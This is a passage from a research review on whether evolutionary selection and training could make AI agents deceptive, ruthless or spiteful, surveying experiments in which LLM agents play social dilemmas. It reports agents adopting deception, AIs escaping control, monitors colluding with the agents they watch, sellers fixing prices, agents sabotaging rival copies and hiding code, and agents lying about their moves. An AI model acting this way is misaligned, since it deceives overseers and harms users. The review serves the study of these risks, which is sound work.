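The reply holds for an AI that schemes to protect itself, but deception can spread without a selfish motive. In the model described earlier, misleading answers score better, so an AI that gives them can survive without planning to. *Evolving Deception* (2026) likewise reports that when AI agents revised their own strategies, competition led them to adopt deceptive ones and keep them. The disagreement is then about how reliably developers detect deception and whether they discard a profitable model when they find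 it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce dominant, self-preserving AIs if AIs had "gone feral", meaning that they had escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computers and money. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own evolution to blind selection, since such AIs could design their successors deliberately. An AI would design its successors to serve its own aims, however, so this would protect people only if those aims already included human welfare.

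### Ruthlessness without evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that an AI could also become ruthless without competing against other AIs. Unless researchers invent new techniques, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its aims, and not to care whether people live or die.

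Byrnes starts his argument with two explanations, both workable in practice, of how an AI can do anything impressive. One is imitation, in which a model learns what a skilled person would do and does the same. Byrnes thinks today's language models get most of their ability this way, and he agrees that they aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work roughly this way. Such a search finds any means that succeeds, so a rule such as "it's bad to lie" becomes, in his words, "it's bad to get caught lying".

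He then argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Either language models will stay limited and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will give them the full power of consequentialism. He concludes that in both cases superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

A reader objected in a comment that training on top of imitation might produce systems that plan well but keep human-like goals, and that developers already use a growing amount of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they could invent new sciences as people have. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks the choice would have to depend on which ideas work, and that selecting ideas this way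 would dilute what the models had learned from people over time.

The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is from pursuing consequences to being ruthless. People pursued consequences when they invented science, and most people aren't sociopaths. Byrnes accepts this but attributes it to social instincts that evolution gave people and that nobody knows how to build into an AI. His argument depends on imitation failing to pass on those instincts, or on further training removing them, and nobody has shown either for systems that don't yet exist.

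Domestication doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because that argument doesn't depend on selection between AIs. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside the related argument that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal. If Byrnes is right, every AI built the same way would be harmful, so harmful AIs wouldn't start as rare mutants among cooperators. The only mechanisms left would be those that work on purely selfish agents, such as retaliation between equals.

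### Cooperating and caring

A selfish agent can cooperate reliably for years when its partners are able to retaliate. It stops as soon as cheating becomes profitable, for example because it can change its name or no longer needs the partner. An agent that also cares about its partner has a further reason to cooperate. If it values each unit of the partner's gain at a fraction a of its own, cheating stops being attractive, roughly, when

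a + w·i > c/b.

If b = 3 and c = 1, whether an agent with a = 0 helps depends entirely on its chance of meeting the other agent again (w) and being recognised (i). With a = 0.2 and w = 0.9, it helps if i is at least 0.15. With a above one third, it helps even strangers it will never see again.

These agents are hard to tell apart in games where partners can retaliate, because both kinds cooperate. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes proposes that most people fall into the second group because the human brain rewards them for the approval of others, even when they only imagine what a friend would think. As a result, they follow norms with some pride even when nobody is watching. He suggests that some sociopaths lack this "Approval Reward".

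Rewarding an AI for good conduct may not have the same result. Byrnes imagines pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and expects the robot to come to want people to notice it following the rules. Language models do behave in some ways like people who seek approval, which he would expect because they imitate human writing, but he takes no position on whether more powerful versions would still do so.

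Selection on payoffs alone does little to favour caring agents. A caring agent only loses by helping partners who can't reciprocate, unless others can recognise that it cares and treat it better. Frank argued that human emotions solve this problem because other people can see them. Developers could avoid the problem by selecting caring agents directly, as dog breeders select gentle dogs, but they would first need a test that can tell a caring agent from a merely prudent one.

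### Selecting for spite

Some training could make agents worse than selfish. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, and describes several ways training might produce it. Training might favor spite because it can make threats more credible, since others give way to an agent that seems willing to suffer in a fight. An AI can also learn spite from people who take revenge even when they gain nothing by it, or develop it when a habit learned in one setting carries over badly to another.

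Spite can also arise when developers score agents relative to their rivals. Suppose two agents would each earn 10, and one can give up 1 to make the other lose 3. If it attacks, it ends with 9 and its rival with 7. A developer who keeps the higher scorer will keep the attacker, while a developer who keeps any agent that earns at least 10 will reject it. If a hundred agents compete for one place, attacking a single rival doesn't help either, because 98 unharmed agents still have 10. Extortion did well only in very small populations for the same reason.

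Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting agents on absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games. They are not confident this would work in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. Developers also want agents that sometimes punish cheats, and it may be hard to tell justified punishment from spite. A less spiteful AI could get worse deals if its rivals know it is reluctant to fight, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

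### AIs that police each other

Hendrycks suggests, as one of several safeguards, that AIs could form coalitions to restrain any AI that tries to exploit others. This idea is based on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, in which ordinary foragers jointly controlled a would-be tyrant. People may be unable to follow what very capable AIs are doing, so it makes sense to let other AIs help watch them.

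The foragers were separate people, each with reason to fear the tyrant. AI monitors may have much more in common with the agent they watch. If each of five monitors has an independent 50 per cent chance of reporting a cheat, the cheat escapes all of them about 3 per cent of the time. If the monitors are copies that always make the same decision, the cheat escapes half the time. Monitors from different developers would be safer, as long as they don't learn to cooperate with the agents they are supposed to report.

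Mutual policing also doesn't determine which rules the agents enforce. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, including one that hurts the group. A society of AIs could punish cheating among its members but ignore cheating against people, or even punish members who reported it. To prevent this, people would need to be able to bring complaints and have the AIs act on them, which again requires a way to hold a more capable party to its agreement.

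A more ambitious idea is to train AIs together in simulated societies, where agents that deceive or exploit others lose partners and get punished. This would probably teach them to cooperate with agents that can retaliate. The warnings from Macé and colleagues apply here too, because training many agents together can favour harsh punishers. If everyone cooperates because the threatened punishment is extreme, nobody carries it out in training, so nothing selects against its severity. The agents might then take excessive revenge the first time someone cheated them outside the simulation.

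The simulated society would also need members who are too weak to retaliate, since people may be in that position later. Developers could subtract any harm to these members from an agent's score. Even a selfish agent would treat them well if it understood the scoring, so developers would also have to observe how agents behave when they believe they aren't being scored.

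## What experiments with populations of LLM agents have found

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by having large language models play social dilemmas with each other. In most experiments, an agent is a language model that reads the rules and history of a game as text and replies with a move. In some, the model writes a complete strategy, which a computer then plays. Selection among these agents has favoured cooperation in some games and selfishness in others.

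### Letting the better-scoring models spread

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to earn as many points as it could for itself in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns more.

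When each game lasted only one round, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually contributed nothing. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of playing again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see what the new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
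- Under mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator, which follows a published plan. It might cooperate if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise.
- Under a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), a contract could require a model that defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would then keep only 1, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating.

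All four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in theory. Cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a 50 per cent chance of another round is enough for repetition to sustain cooperation.

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues measured what the models earned in every combination, then applied the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting with each model at an equal share of the population. The table shows average earnings across the four games, on a scale where 0 per cent is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

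| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, as it removes cooperators from a one-shot donation game. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same selection rule applied to the same six models led to nearly full cooperation.

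Selection under these mechanisms may have removed poor players more than ruthless ones. GPT-4o would have earned only 64 per cent in the final population under repetition, where the average was 99 per cent. It sometimes randomised its moves to stay unpredictable, even after recognising that one move was best.

Contracts also gave models a new way to exploit each other. When all six models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent under contracts and Claude only 56 per cent, because the payments moved points between players. Claude was sometimes too generous. Selection largely solved this problem by making the models that exploited this generosity rarer.

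### Aggressive strategies in a small population

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. Each simulated population had 12 agents, and each agent drew its strategies from one of these sets. Selection followed a Moran process, in which the computer repeatedly copies one agent, favouring those with high payoffs, and deletes another at random until only one attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) is left.

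He ran each combination of model, prompt and starting population 500 times. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so 4 aggressive agents out of 12 would take over in a third of the runs. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, from the lowest to the highest of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

| Starting population | Expected by chance | Without errors | With 10% errors |
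|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance in all 12 combinations, even when they started as the majority. They lost because the cooperative strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated in every round with each other but in only 3 per cent of rounds with aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies therefore earned about 1.1 points per round against cooperative strategies, which earned 3 against each other.

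Long matches also helped cooperators. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so a constant defector facing tit-for-tat would earn 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, an average of 1.004 per round. In a two-round match, it would average 3, as much as each player earns when both cooperate.

Errors helped aggressive agents in every combination, as one would expect if the cooperative strategies resemble tit-for-tat. Aggressive agents usually won when they began as the majority and 10 per cent of moves went wrong. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations in which they won more often than chance, though his table shows three.

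Claude's aggressive agents took over more often when it was asked to criticise and improve its strategies. With an aggressive majority and no errors, they took over in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent under the ordinary prompt. But the improved strategies were also less aggressive. They earned 2.4 points per round from each other, compared with 1 for the original ones, so the agents that took over must have cooperated much of the time rather than always defecting.

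Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. This is weak evidence about the companies' training methods, because Google's two models differed considerably from each other, and each company's model also turned its own strategies into code. He also cites a larger study by Willis and others, which used hundreds of agents and a different process of cultural selection, and in which newer models made outcomes worse.

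### When agents can read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied agents that can inspect each other far more closely than people can. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing a move. A program could therefore cooperate only with those it predicts will cooperate in return. Two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

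The researchers first tested whether language models understand such programs by showing 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked the models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were removed, and 84 per cent when nearly all the names in the code were scrambled. These answers were more accurate than people's guesses about strangers, but the test would count a program as cooperative even if it cheated in the eleventh round.

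Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs under three sets of instructions. Cooperative agents had to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents could mislead the other player, and payoff-maximising agents had no restrictions. Agents played in pairs for ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match, each agent could study the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

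Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type to make much use of feints (code written to mislead). They gained little from these tactics and did not substantially outperform their opponents. All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents.

The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which type of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Payoff-maximising agents took over in this game from every starting mix.

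### Why the winner depends on the game

The difference between these two games probably comes from how easily a victim can retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program of a few lines can copy the other player's last move, and Kimi-K2's agents soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, a program has to navigate the grid, detect when the other player takes its coins and choose a response. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that such a program is harder to write. An exploiter does better when its victims can't retaliate effectively, even if the payoffs would otherwise allow cooperation.

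The starting mix also matters when a cooperative population and a deceptive one would both be stable. Whichever type is common enough at the start can then win, as with tit-for-tat and constant defection. Zúñiga Bolívar's results depended on the starting mix for a similar reason.

"Deceptive" also describes the agents' instructions, which they may not have always followed. Since agents in the prisoner's dilemma moved towards simple reciprocal strategies, a stable population of agents told to be deceptive may often cooperate.

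### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment on reputation in which language models played a donation game under selection. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In his later experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, so the ranking of companies may change.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, point out two problems with that experiment. The agents learned about others' dealings from a central source, and the game had a fixed end, so self-interested agents had no good reason to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues also used a donation game, but their agents spread the information themselves, and no two met more than once. After each meeting, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor, choosing one of five tones, from praise to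 harsh criticism.

Gossip can provably sustain cooperation if agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, which is the same threshold as for retaliation. Universal defection is also stable, so we cannot predict from the proof whether language models will cooperate. The table shows how often agents helped in a game with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
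|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip greatly increased cooperation in every model. The lower figures are rough because the researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen3-235B. Each agent made only about four decisions as a donor, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation would last.

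When the game had a known end, most of the reasoning models defected even when agents could gossip, as theory predicts. Some chat models still cooperated, against their own interests. The chat models also tended to comment neutrally on defectors, much as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged free riders leniently in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The gossip results are far better than CoopEval's results for reputation, which secured only 23 to 32 per cent of the possible gains. Models there cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The fuller record also led to less cooperation than the shorter one.

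The two experiments used different games and mostly different models, so it is hard to tell why gossip worked better. Verbal judgements may help because agents can learn from them how to interpret an act. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant a good report. Even then, several models did worse than with gossip.

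### Defectors and liars in the group

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less often as more of them met it and warned the rest.

A later experiment included two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted false reports. However, one operator with many accounts could create far more than two liars, and an agent that had never met anyone involved would have no experience to check their reports against.

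In another version, donors could send messages about their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models stayed mostly honest and cooperative. Some weaker ones defected but claimed to have helped, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether models notice a liar. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so false ones eventually contradicted true ones. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

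Too much distrust can also hurt, particularly if only one victim knows about a cheat. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one member. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Many groups therefore failed to share or to believe what only one member knew.

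### Whether one agent can make a group cooperate

The experiments so far mostly compare agents with fixed dispositions. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single agent could change other agents' behaviour by arguing with them. They used the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Before each of the ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and votes. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

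In one experiment, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation written by Kimi-K2, and called the result a seed agent. A team of five Qwen agents without this training cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed agent raised the figure to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seed agents cooperated in 95.6 per cent of rounds.

Two control experiments suggest that the seed's arguments for cooperation accounted for about 21 to 24 points of the roughly 37-point rise. Cooperation was 38 per cent when the single seed could announce its vote but give no arguments, and 41 per cent when the researchers replaced the seed with an agent trained on general reasoning.

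The effect also depended on the story around the game. In a later set of five runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent when the teams were sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent when they were fighting a trade war, even though the payoffs were the same. In teams of 10 or 15, a single seed was enough for almost complete cooperation in both stories.

Part of the effect lasted after the researchers removed the seeds. In teams that had reached a high level of cooperation with one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent. The agents could still see the previous round's result, so they may have been following a successful habit without having adopted the seed's reasons.

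Persuasion can spread defection just as well. When Hsing and colleagues placed a seed agent trained to argue for defecting among untrained LLaMA agents, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. One persuasive sociopath could do similar damage to a group without cheating anyone in it.

A seed has unusual influence in a team discussion because everyone hears it. The researchers also used Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents trade in pairs to avoid starving. A population of only trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of its trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for an untrained population, but because every agent in the first population was trained, this does not show that one agent changed the others. When trained agents made up 20 or 40 per cent of a mixed population, untrained agents traded no more successfully with each other than before. At 50 per cent, their success rate rose slightly,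 from 34.8 to 38.2 per cent, with a larger improvement late in the simulation.

Nothing in the study selects against the seeds. In the Red-Black Game, teammates share one score, so a seed never earns less than the rest of its team. The training examples left out reasoning that favoured retaliation, which would tend to make the seeds cooperate unconditionally. If one team always cooperated and its opponent always defected, the cooperating team would lose 150 points and the defecting team would gain 150. If higher-scoring teams spread, persuading a team to cooperate whatever its opponents do could make it easier for defectors to take over.

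An earlier study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), examined how agents influence each other without talking. It used 16 simple programs that learned by trial and error over 30,000 episodes. Each could see what the others had last done, choose a partner and play a prisoner's dilemma. Some learned only from their own payoffs, while others received extra rewards for moral or immoral behaviour. One type was rewarded for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. This makes it a better model of a sociopath than an ordinary defector, because it is rewarded for exploiting others even when it gains nothing else.

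Tennant and colleagues report that some types of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation. As in the seed experiments, agents changed their behaviour but no type became more common, so we cannot tell which types would have survived selection.

### Cooperation without adaptation

An agent may cooperate only out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

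If every player contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best by reaching the target when p is above one half, and by contributing nothing when p is below one half. When p is zero, a contribution only reduces what the contributor keeps.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. Most groups were six copies of one model, two models in different proportions, or one model with five scripted partners. With the ordinary instructions, four of the models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. The table shows the average contribution per player in groups of copies. The last three columns show games in which the researchers used neutral wording and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered.

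| Model | No risk, ordinary instructions | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neither self-interest nor concern for others explains why models contribute when there is no risk. Giving Claude and Gemini an explicit selfish goal nearly stopped these contributions, but both still contributed their full share when the risk was only 10 per cent. A very cautious player might do the same. Yet when the researchers separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna which choice paid more on average, they mostly answered correctly and then played as before.

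The models did not adapt fully to their partners either. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, they made the best response in only 186, and in all of those the best response was to contribute the usual equal share. Qwen and Grok kept contributing a lot even after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

One unreliable member could make a group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group failed in 19 of 30 games, usually because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round. A group that contributes exactly enough to reach the target will miss it if any member gives even slightly less.

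### Why a small group selects the worst contributor

Huynh and colleagues then simulated selection among the five models. Each agent compared its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random, and the more the other earned, the more likely the agent was to copy it. In a population of six, the size of one group, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the other models in its group. When the risk was 90 per cent, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time after selection, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random.

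For example, suppose five players contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18, so the pool falls 2 short. At a 90 per cent risk, the five expect to keep 2 each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth has lowered its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but it still expects more than anyone else in the group. If the others copy whoever earns most, they will copy the player who caused the shortfall.

In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly an equal share, when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. Selection began to favour Gemini with only seven or eight agents, because players in a failing group then compete with players in successful groups, who keep 20 each. Extortion and spite depend on small populations for the same reason.

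At a 10 per cent risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations. The winner also changed when the researchers removed one of the candidate models or made selection weak, so these results are better evidence of the effect of population size than of which model would win elsewhere.

### Copies that fail together or fight each other

Most of these populations contain several copies of the same model. Anthropic found that copies often make the same choice when their instructions and circumstances are similar. When its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. A more varied population might have included a few agents that kept cooperating and helped the rest recover.

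Copies can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. These sellers would score well for cooperation in most of the studies described here, which count only the players' payoffs and leave out customers.

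Copies of the same model still harmed each other when their instructions conflicted. In another test, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others were there, and they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

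Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, and agents sometimes apologised and removed their harmful code. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. But the more capable Mythos models also often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. Under the kinship argument, identical copies should help each other, but these behaved like rivals because each had a different task. They may not have known that the others were copies.

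### Weak points of the experiments

Many of the models were old or small when the results appeared. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, behaved very differently in CoopEval from the newer models. Researchers often choose cheap models because they need to run thousands of games, so their results may not apply to the systems that companies trust with important work. The findings also don't follow a simple trend with ability. Newer models in CoopEval defected more in single games, whereas stronger reasoning models in the gossip study cooperated when doing so benefited them.

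Models may also look more cooperative in familiar games than they would elsewhere, because their training data contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat. In CoopEval, the models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as an ordinary situation, such as a trade negotiation, before turning the strategies into programs. Aggressive agents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash then won 24 per cent of the balanced runs without errors, up from 2 per cent without the disguise.

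Small changes in instructions can affect results as much as the mechanism being tested. One sentence about a selfish goal nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude Haiku 4.5, and changing the story greatly altered a seed agent's influence. Two studies that use the same game and model can therefore reach different conclusions. Many conditions also had only three, five or ten runs, although the researchers could often combine results from several conditions.

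The agents had nothing at stake but points, and many behaved selfishly or deceptively because the researchers had told them to. Such experiments can show which strategies succeed, but they don't measure how often models would exploit people without those instructions. Anthropic's translation test is more realistic, since the agents had real computers and did not have to be told to harm anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had real targets. Neither case involved selection over many generations.

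The researchers usually calculated selection by putting measured payoffs into a formula to work out which agents would become more common. Real users and developers might keep an agent for its price, speed or pleasant manner, even if it earns less in dealings with others.

The researchers also applied the formulas only to the agents they had supplied, six models in CoopEval and three types of agent in the Coin Game, so no new exploiter could arise to take advantage of the winners. Cooperative agents that beat a few existing rivals may still lose to one designed to defeat them. Huynh and colleagues cite a study in which the agents' instructions could evolve. In that study, selection between individuals led to defection, while selection between groups kept the agents cooperative.

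These methods are also poorly suited to finding a small, lasting minority of exploiters. Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations always ran until one attitude had replaced the others, and Huynh and colleagues assumed in their calculations that each new type either takes over or dies out before another appears. Researchers could look for such a minority by running the experiment described earlier for Mealey's theory with AI agents, varying the number of exploiters and comparing what they earn.
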